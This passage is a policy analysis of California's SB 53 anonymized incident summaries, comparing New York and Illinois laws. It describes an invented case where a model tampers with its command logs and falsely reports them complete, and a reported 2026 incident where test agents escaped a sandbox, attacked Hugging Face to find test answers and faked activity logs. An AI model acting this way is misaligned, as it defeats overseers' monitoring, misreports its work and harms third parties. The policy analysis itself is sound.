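# Anonymized and aggregated public reports on confidential AI safety filings

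## What a summary report is and why legislators chose it

A summary report is a periodic document in which a government agency describes what AI developers have told it in confidence about the safety of their systems. The agency anonymizes the filings by removing names and other details that would identify the company. It also aggregates them, combining filings into totals or general findings so that no single filing is shown.

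The arrangement comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first summary reports are due from 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Who files, and what

The Act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose system trained on a broad range of data, like the ones behind chatbots) that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties. According to the California Assembly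 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the two tiers put the stricter obligations on the better-resourced companies and keep a baseline for the other frontier developers.

Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model. Large frontier developers also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state receives three other kinds of document in confidence.

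| Filing | Who sends it | Who receives it | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Any frontier developer, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Yearly, by Cal OES |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set | Cal OES | None required |
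| Employee report | Staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General | Yearly, by the Attorney General |

A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event, including a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES.

The internal-use risk summary covers a company's assessments of the catastrophic risk from running models for its own purposes, often before any release.

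An employee report differs from both because a member of staff writes it, not the company. The employee may report that the company's activities seem to pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company seems to have broken the Act. Employees can also take such concerns to a federal authority or to someone with authority inside the company.

### One incident, from the company to the public

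Suppose that Larkmoor AI, an invented company, sends Cal OES this report:

> Larkmoor AI, 26 May 2026. On 12 May our unreleased model Heron 4 was repairing software on our Reno training cluster. It edited the program that logs its commands, so that 41 commands were not recorded, and then wrote in its daily status note that logging was working. An engineer noticed the gap on 14 May. During the gap the model could have copied the weights of Heron 3. We think this qualifies because the model deceived us to get around our monitoring, nobody was testing it for such behavior, and the lapse materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The incident arose from internal use.

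(A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) The report contains what the Act asks for: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain account, and whether internal use was involved.

At first, only people at Larkmoor know about the incident. The company has 15 days from the discovery on 14 May to report it to Cal OES, and can amend the report later if it learns more. Had the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkmoor would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

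Staff at Cal OES must then review the report, but they may choose whether to review reports from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass the report on, for example to the Governor or the Legislature, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, reported in December 2025 that even these recipients may get a redacted version. Cal OES must restrict access to internal-use risk summaries further, to personnel with a specific need to know.

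Larkmoor's report is exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act, the state's law on access to government documents, so a journalist who requests it will not get it. Unless Larkmoor discloses the incident or somebody leaks it, outsiders will first learn of it from whatever Cal OES includes in its yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor.

### The same incident in four versions

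The full version above lets a reader ask Larkmoor whether it has fixed its logging program, and lets an engineer at a rival company check whether her own models could do the same. A hacker can also learn from it that software on the Reno cluster has a weak point.

Redaction means publishing the filing itself with some passages removed:

> Larkmoor AI, 26 May 2026. On 12 May our unreleased model Heron 4 was repairing software on ██████. It edited ██████, so that ██ commands left no trace, and then wrote in its daily status note that logging was working. An engineer noticed the gap in the logs on 14 May. During the gap the model could have ██████. The incident arose from internal use.

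The redactions remove most of what the hacker and the rival company's engineer wanted, but they leave Larkmoor's name and the date. A reader can compare the incident with Larkmoor's published framework and check whether the company did what it had promised. The reader can also see from the black bars that something is missing, and roughly how much.

SB 53 does use redaction in the documents that companies publish themselves. The company chooses what to redact, describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can, and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

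An anonymized version might read:

In spring 2026, a model in internal use at a frontier developer tampered with the record of its activity and then reported that the record was complete. Staff found the problem within days, although nobody was testing the model for such behavior at the time.

The anonymized account still shows that such an incident can happen in ordinary work and that people caught this one fairly quickly, but it leaves no way to hold anyone responsible. If next year's report contains a similar paragraph, the reader can't tell whether the same company failed both times.

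Aggregation leaves something like this, again with invented figures:

In 2026, Cal OES reviewed seven critical safety incidents. In four of them, a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. Five of the seven arose from internal use.

From the summary, the reader learns how many incidents there were and of what kinds, which no single story could show, and can compare the count with next year's. The summary leaves out how anyone found the problems and how close any of them came to doing harm. Larkmoor's two-day gap in a log adds one to the count, as a far worse event would.

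California requires information that is both anonymized and aggregated. On a strict reading, the paragraph about the unnamed developer is anonymized but not aggregated, because it describes a single filing.

### The reasons behind the design

The thinking goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which policy should draw on developers' expertise because they know the most about their models, but outsiders need some way to check their claims. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say.

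Incident data matters to this approach because legislators face what both reports call an evidence dilemma. They may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Regular reports from companies are meant to ease this dilemma, but companies weren't reporting much on their own. According to CalMatters, only three of 13 companies in a study by Bommasani's group regularly reported incidents.

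None of this requires secrecy, and Bommasani and colleagues wanted policy to favor public disclosure in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. They accepted that some information should go only to selected recipients, such as a government agency or a credible auditor. Their report and the legislative record contain three arguments for restricting incident reports in this way.

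One reason concerns trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues sorted commercial information by who already has it. Publishing what a developer's competitors already know does the developer little or no harm. The developer can also share information its competitors lack with the government at little risk, if the government keeps it secure. For example, Larkmoor's rivals might learn a good deal from a precise account of how Larkmoor runs its training clusters, but Cal OES can have that account without the rivals seeing it.

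The security argument is similar. The working group thinks general facts about the risks of AI models can be public, especially where other models have already shown the same risks, but that details of a specific weakness need more care and should go first to the people who can fix it. Legislators adopted a version of this argument when they drafted the exemption from the Public Records Act. The California constitution requires them to justify any limit on public access to official documents, and they wrote in their draft finding that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

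The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, objected even to confidential filing. They warned that Cal OES would hold material that criminals and foreign adversaries would like to steal, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe.

The last argument is that confidentiality can encourage people to report. Bommasani and colleagues noted that some reporting systems accept confidential or anonymized reports for this reason. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration.

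Companies' willingness to report matters even though the law makes reporting compulsory, because the company discovers the incident and decides whether it qualifies. A company that expects bad publicity has a reason to decide that it doesn't. SB 53 also provides for some voluntary reports, including reports from the public and reports about less powerful models.

A summary report is meant to address these arguments while still giving the public some information. It fits the working group's outline of an incident reporting system, where the designer must decide which events count, what the reports contain, who files them, and who receives the individual reports or statistics drawn from them. California chose to send the individual reports to the state and the statistics to the public.

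### How the summary got into SB 53

Under SB 1047, companies would have given redacted safety records to both the public and the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full text.

Its successor, SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, initially included no public summary. The version of 8 July 2025 had developers send their incident reports to the Attorney General but did not require anyone to tell the public what was in them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified this as a problem in *SB 53* (2025), its 16 July analysis, which has the same title as the September one. If only the Attorney General saw the reports, the committee reasoned, other decision-makers who could act on a serious risk might overlook it. The committee wanted a summary to spread the information more widely, and Wiener agreed to add one.

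Under the July amendments, the Attorney General alone would produce a single yearly report from 1 January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information from incident reports, employee reports and summaries of independent safety audits. The amendments would have made those audits compulsory from 2030. They also exempted the documents underlying the yearly report from the Public Records Act.

The committee also said that the public would not learn trade secrets, the identity of the person reporting, or which developer the report was about. It understood "anonymized" from the beginning as protecting companies too, though a reader could easily take the word to cover only the individuals who file reports.

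By 5 September the bill no longer required audits or audit summaries. Wiener had also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so fewer events would be reported to the state. Incident reports now went to Cal OES, while employee reports still went to the Attorney General, and each office would write its own yearly summary. Incident reports may have been moved partly because the committee had asked in July whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

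The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis partly reflects the older plan. One passage describes Cal OES as summarizing both incident and employee reports, in nearly the same words the July analysis used for the Attorney General. But the document's list of the bill's provisions and a later passage on whistleblowers divide the work between the two offices.

Another September change probably mattered more to outsiders than the choice of agency. In July the bill still required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use on their own websites, with redactions where necessary. The September text replaced this requirement with the confidential internal-use risk summary, which neither of the two yearly reports has to cover.

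## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The bill that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 kept the September changes. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets out Cal OES's duty to summarize incidents in three short paragraphs, now section 22757.13(g) of the Business and Professions Code. New York and Illinois later copied most of the wording but made a few changes, some of which close gaps in California's law.

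### California's duty, clause by clause

SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a report every year "beginning January 1, 2027", which could give it until later in 2027 to produce the first one. By contrast, the same bill requires a different report from the Department of Technology "on or before January 1, 2027", which is plainly a deadline. The California Legislative Counsel's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's public register of agency reports, gives the Cal OES due date as 1 January 2027. A report published in March would be late under the register, but arguably not under the statute. SB 53 has no penalty for an agency that misses the date.

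The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines twelve terms for the chapter, but not "anonymized" or "aggregated", and it does not list figures the report must include. Cal OES could comply with a page of totals or a long set of general findings. It also has little power to define the terms by regulation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm briefing, New York gave its agency broad rulemaking authority and California did not. Whoever writes the first California report will probably do the most to define the phrase, and the small number of companies will make it harder to keep them anonymous.

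The report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the preceding report, so the review date determines which year's report includes an incident. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented company from the previous section, discovers another incident on 20 December 2026. The company has until 4 January 2027 to report it. If Cal OES has already finished its first report by then, the incident will first appear in the report due on 1 January 2028, more than a year after Larkmoor found it. The first report has no predecessor, so it presumably goes back to 1 January 2026, when the Act took effect.

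"Reviewed" also excludes reports from the public that Cal OES chose not to look at and incidents that companies never reported. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for them.

The second paragraph of subdivision (g) limits what Cal OES may print. The report can't include information that would compromise any of the following:

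- a frontier developer's trade secrets
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

Cal OES must also leave out anything that another federal or state law prohibits it from including. Damage to a developer's reputation is not one of the listed reasons for leaving information out, so Cal OES can publish information that would do only that, as long as it is anonymized and aggregated.

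These prohibitions are strict, and Cal OES has little guidance on applying them. Legislators didn't specify how likely or serious the harm must be before information "compromises" a trade secret, and they didn't require Cal OES to consult the developer. A company that redacts its own published documents must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, but Cal OES doesn't have to tell readers that it has left something out. If a report has only two sentences on incidents from internal use, readers won't know whether there was little to report or Cal OES removed the rest.

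### How the report reaches the public

Under the third paragraph, Cal OES must "transmit" the report to the Legislature and the Governor, but subdivision (g) does not require publication. The public gets access through California's *Government Code section 9795*, an older law that covers agency reports in general.

Under section 9795, Cal OES files the report electronically with the chief clerical officer of each chamber and with the Legislative Counsel, whose office keeps the register. The report must include a summary of no more than one page, which Cal OES sends to every member of the Legislature. Members get the full report only if they ask for it. Many legislators may therefore see only a one-page summary of a report that already condenses the filings.

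Section 9795 also requires a state agency to post its report on its website and to include in the report a web address for downloading it and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy. Cal OES must therefore publish the report, but section 9795 sets no deadline for posting it.

Subdivision (g) cites "Section 9795" without naming the Government Code, which is a small drafting flaw because subdivision (g) is in a different code. The parallel provision for the Attorney General does name the Government Code. The omission shouldn't matter in practice, because section 9795 applies to any report that a law requires a state agency to submit to the Legislature, whether or not that law mentions the section.

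The public can also find the report through an online register. California's *Government Code section 10242.5* requires the Legislative Counsel to keep a public list of the reports that agencies must file, with each report's due date, the date the agency filed it, and a link if the agency supplies one. Anyone can therefore check whether Cal OES is late.

In August 2026, the register showed no filing for the incident report, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page had nothing on frontier AI. This is unsurprising, since the report was not due for more than four months.

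### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Its reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, part of the state's General Business Law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

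| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Attorney General |
| First report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Incident information | Anonymized and aggregated, on incidents Cal OES has reviewed | Anonymized and aggregated, on incidents the office has reviewed | Anonymized and aggregated, on incidents the agency or the Attorney General has reviewed |
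| Other contents | None required | Information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety; any recommended changes to the law; relevant developments | Information the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety; any recommended changes to the law; relevant developments |
| Exclusions | Information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other law prohibits | Same as California | Same as California |
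| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Governor, majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior members from each side on two technology committees | General Assembly and Governor |
| Duty to publish | Yes, under Government Code section 9795 | None in section 1422 | None in the Act |

The Illinois date is a true deadline, but it falls two years after the law takes effect. The law sets no later starting date for incident reports, so the first Illinois summary could cover two years of reports. An agency that wants to compare its figures with California's will have to split its own by year.

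Adding up the three states' figures would be a worse mistake. The laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident and largely apply to the same companies, so Larkmoor may have to report one event to all three states, and each could count it. Unless the agencies coordinate, a reader who sees five incidents in each report can't tell whether the total is five, fifteen, or something in between. The states may also put the same incident in different years, because companies have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois but 15 days in California.

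The extra contents give the New York and Illinois agencies more discretion over what to publish than Cal OES has. In both laws, the words "anonymized and aggregated" apply to the information about incidents but not to the separate item on whatever the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. If a company has already described an incident on its own website, for example, New York's office could arguably name the company and discuss the incident in the same report. The exclusions would still apply, and the office would need to avoid revealing which of its anonymized figures came from that company.

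Both agencies can also recommend changes to the law they administer. This seems useful, since the people who read the incident reports are well placed to notice when the definition of a critical safety incident misses something important. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes. It must consider each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That yearly review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident.

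California has also begun to reconsider the definition. In September 2026, Newsom asked Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency how the state could widen the range of incidents that companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals to change the law, so the first California summary will still use the 2025 text unless the Legislature acts very quickly.

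Publication is less certain outside California. The Illinois Act only requires the agency to send the summary to the General Assembly and the Governor, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls it a "public report". New York's list of recipients is narrower and leaves out ordinary members of both chambers. In both states, though, the exemptions from public-records law cover the companies' filings and don't mention the summary, so a resident who requests it should have a good chance of getting it. Legislators can also release it themselves.

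### The Attorney General's report on employee disclosures

Section 22757.14(d) requires California's second summary. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information about employee reports. It goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and section 9795 requires the Attorney General to post it online. The exclusions match those for Cal OES, except that the Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. This could remove a lot of detail, since the team that assesses catastrophic risk at a company may be small enough for colleagues to guess who complained.

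The two California reports differ in subject as well as in author. Employees can report two kinds of problems that would not show up in Cal OES's figures. They can report that the company has broken the Act, for instance by ignoring its own published framework, even if no incident has occurred. They can also report a danger from a model below the computing threshold for a frontier model, because the whistleblower provisions cover foundation models more broadly.

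The Attorney General's report will still miss many of the concerns that employees raise. It covers only employee reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, and SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to review them, though it does require Cal OES to review what developers send. It is also limited to reports from the safety staff whom SB 53 covers. An engineer on another team may have protection under California's general whistleblower law, but the Attorney General doesn't have to summarize her report.

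The Attorney General's totals also exclude concerns raised only inside the company. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. A company could receive twenty serious complaints through this channel, and the totals would be the same whether it resolved all of them or none.

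The two offices' reports can also overlap. If the Larkmoor engineer who noticed the gap in the logs also wrote to the Attorney General, Cal OES would count an incident and the Attorney General would count an employee report. With names and details removed, a reader couldn't tell that both counts came from the same event.

Neither New York nor Illinois requires anything similar. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois protects employees who report to its agency or its Attorney General, but the required summary of incidents doesn't have to cover their reports. The agency could mention them as information relevant to safety.

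### No summary of internal-use risk

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, hosts the web page for the state's confidential reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES receives both incident reports and internal-use risk summaries through this portal. But subdivision (g) covers only critical safety incidents, and no other provision of SB 53 requires the state to tell the public what the risk summaries contain.

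Suppose Larkmoor had tested Heron 4 in March 2026, two months before the model tampered with its logs, and had found that it could probably disable the monitoring on Larkmoor's training clusters. The finding would belong in Larkmoor's next internal-use risk summary. Cal OES would count the May incident in its yearly report and note that it arose from internal use. The public would not learn that Larkmoor had found the weakness beforehand, or that three other developers had found the same weakness in their own models but had not yet had an incident.

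The documents that companies publish only partly fill the gap. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches the risks of internal use, but not the results. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a model, but under SB 53 this means only making the model available to a third party for use. Larkmoor therefore doesn't have to publish those summaries for Heron 4 if it never releases the model.

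A California company that sets its own filing schedule has to tell only Cal OES, so outsiders may have no way to find out which schedule it chose or whether it filed at all. Subdivision (g) doesn't forbid Cal OES from including in its public report how many summaries it received and how many were late, and such a count seems unlikely to compromise a trade secret. But a future director could just as easily drop the count.

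The New York and Illinois laws allow more disclosure than California's. Their agencies may, but need not, include general findings from the risk summaries in their public reports as information relevant to frontier model safety. In New York, developers also need the office's agreement to submit the summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which includes the duty to submit internal-use risk summaries, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report on its website. Outsiders could learn whether a particular company had submitted its summaries, even if they never learned what was in them. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in section 15, so an auditor could find nothing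 wrong at a company that had concealed an incident.

### Incidents reported only to the federal government

An incident can also be missing from California's summary because the company was allowed to report it elsewhere. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident rules. Its incident reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require companies to report anything to California.

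A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to Cal OES. After that, it complies with the state's incident rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones. If Larkmoor took this route and reported its logging incident only to a federal agency, Cal OES might have no report of it to review or include in its summary. The incident count could fall from one year to the next because companies switched to federal reporting, even if their models behaved no better.

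Cal OES would at least know which companies had switched, because each must declare it. It could warn readers not to trust the trend by noting in the summary that, say, four developers now reported under a federal rule, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so.

New York, like California, lets developers report under a designated federal standard instead. However, they must send New York's office a copy of each incident report when they send the original to the federal authorities, so the office can count the incident as usual. Illinois doesn't require copies. Unlike the other two states, it accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits, so fewer federal rules are likely to qualify.

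If a federal standard did qualify, its effect could be wider in Illinois. In New York, it would replace only the duty to report incidents. In California, it would replace the section on incidents, but developers would still have to send internal-use risk summaries because another section requires them. In Illinois, a developer that meets the federal standard can count as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that the federal standard allows. This could conceivably include the internal-use filings.

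How much the gap matters depends on what Congress does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* examines the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill with its own incident reporting system. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states' in some respects and narrower in others. If Cal OES accepted a definition like that as substantially equivalent, some incidents that companies now report to California might no longer be reported to anyone.

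A federal law could also override the state laws altogether, as the Trump administration has proposed. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Cal OES might then have no new mandatory reports to summarize.

A smaller exception already exists for federal contracts. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If Larkmoor ran Heron 4 for a defense agency under a contract that barred it from telling anyone else about failures, it might not have to report them to Cal OES. A general confidentiality clause with an exception for legal duties probably wouldn't create a strict conflict.

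### Who in government may see the full filings

Some officials can read the confidential filings that the public reports summarize. Subdivision (e) of California's law allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share them within government, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings covered | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | Incident reports |
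| Possible recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | Sender must strongly consider them | Sender may consider them | Sender must strongly consider them |

None of these recipients has a right to the filings under the sharing provisions. A California legislator who wants to know more about the four deception incidents in the summary can ask Cal OES for the reports, but Cal OES can refuse. New York's office must at least consider sending filings to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. In Illinois, companies send incident reports to the agency and the Attorney General at the same time, so the Attorney General doesn't depend on the agency to share them.

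Internal-use risk summaries are again the exception in California, because subdivision (e) doesn't mention them. Cal OES could perhaps decide that an official elsewhere in government meets the need-to-know rule for access. But on the text alone, the Legislature has no clear way to get these documents, and it receives no summary of them. New York's office can send the equivalent filings to any governmental body it chooses.

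California exempts all three kinds of filing from its Public Records Act. In New York, a filing remains exempt from the state's public-records law after the office sends it to another governmental entity, so the office has one less reason to hesitate before sharing it. California's exemption has no such clause, but it covers the reports as a class, so it probably applies to copies held by other state agencies. A copy held by a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and other sensitive material.

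## Which incidents get counted

Cal OES can count an event only if it fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and someone reports it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but Cal OES concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold. California's first summary could therefore show no incidents for a year in which the public learned of several such attacks.

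### The four categories

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. This table simplifies the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law.

| Category | Requires actual harm? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
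| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The second category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than harm to over 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

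- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Some harm never counts, such as harm from information that was already public in much the same form. Losses in share value don't count toward the $1 billion either, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

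Late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer. This wording excludes some events that most people would consider serious. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Heron 3, an older model from the invented company Larkmoor, and kept them for later use, Larkmoor would not have to report the theft. It would also have nothing to report if Heron 4 escaped the company's control and wiped a hospital's appointment records, as long as nobody got hurt and the model hadn't deceived Larkmoor.

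In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that governments would want to hear about such dangers before anyone is harmed, and that officials would learn little from reports limited to massive damage or loss of life. This objection is strong for the second category but weaker for the first and third, where a single injury is enough and a company might otherwise not disclose it.

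Most of the incidents in a typical summary would probably come from the fourth category, because it's the only one that doesn't depend on harm. News reports tend to leave this category out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and CalMatters both described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. If that were correct, Larkmoor would not have had to report that Heron 4 had tampered with its logs.

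### From an event to a count

Before an incident can appear in the total, the developer normally has to discover it, decide that it qualifies and report it. Cal OES then has to review the report.

Developers don't always discover incidents quickly. In the July attack, the victim detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents but doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring. A company that monitors its internal models closely may therefore report more incidents than a careless rival whose models behave worse.

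Deciding whether an event qualifies is often harder. To use the fourth category, a company must decide whether its model was deceptive or just pursued its task in an unexpected way, and whether the event demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this order is wrong, because companies and officials often need a detailed investigation to answer those questions, and incident reports are supposed to help start one. If Larkmoor's lawyers decided that the gap in Heron 4's logs posed no real danger, section 22757.13 would not require the company to tell Cal OES about the event or the lawyers' reasoning.

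Cal OES's reporting form must include the same four items that Larkmoor's report contained: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use. Only the date and the internal-use answer are easy to total. Cal OES could probably work out the category from the stated reasons, but it might not learn how long the incident lasted, how the company noticed it, or whether something similar had happened before. Arnold and Llerena list these among the facts officials would need to judge an incident, and they argue that agencies need investigative powers to get them. Section 22757.13 doesn't expressly let Cal OES demand more detail.

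If a company decides not to report an incident, a member of the public, such as the victim of an attack or a journalist, could still report it through the same portal. Cal OES may review these reports too. But an outsider would struggle to show that a model had deceived its developer, since the evidence is usually inside the company.

SB 53 doesn't specify what happens if Cal OES decides that a reported event isn't a critical safety incident. The yearly summary covers critical safety incidents, so Cal OES would presumably leave the event out. If a company reported a borderline case out of caution and Cal OES left it out, readers of the summary wouldn't know about it.

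It is hard to tell how thoroughly Cal OES can review the reports it receives. Its web page linking to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives neither the number of staff who do this work nor the number of reports received. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Michael Chen, one of the report's thirteen authors, now works at Cal OES, which suggests the office has some expertise. But one appointment is little evidence of how well it could handle several complicated reports at once.

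Legislators seem to have the same difficulty. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The Hugging Face case

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, including one it had not released.

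OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

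In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that gave more details. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

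The attack is not known to have caused any death or bodily injury, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's elements in July, before the METR findings, and concluded that the attack was arguably not reportable.

They found deception possible but uncertain. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs considerably strengthen the case for deception, especially if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents.

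The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. This is narrower than some news reports suggest. KQED, for example, said that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so they thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception.

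The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk seemed to them the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far less than the deaths or billion-dollar losses in the statute. But an attack can demonstrate a risk without coming close to catastrophe, and this one involved two of the definition's three routes to catastrophe: a cyberattack without human direction and models escaping their developer's control. Whether the attack qualified depends largely on how much weight one gives the word "demonstrates".

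Cal OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said at the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His statement is good evidence of how Cal OES reads the law. But the hearing, which is the subject of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), took place before METR published its findings, so the statement doesn't show how the office would treat an incident if it knew from the start that agents had falsified their logs.

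An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even so, the summary California publishes could count none of those attacks.

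### Publicly known incidents in 2026

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* and the KQED and Mission Local reports describe incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. The table below compares them with the definition.

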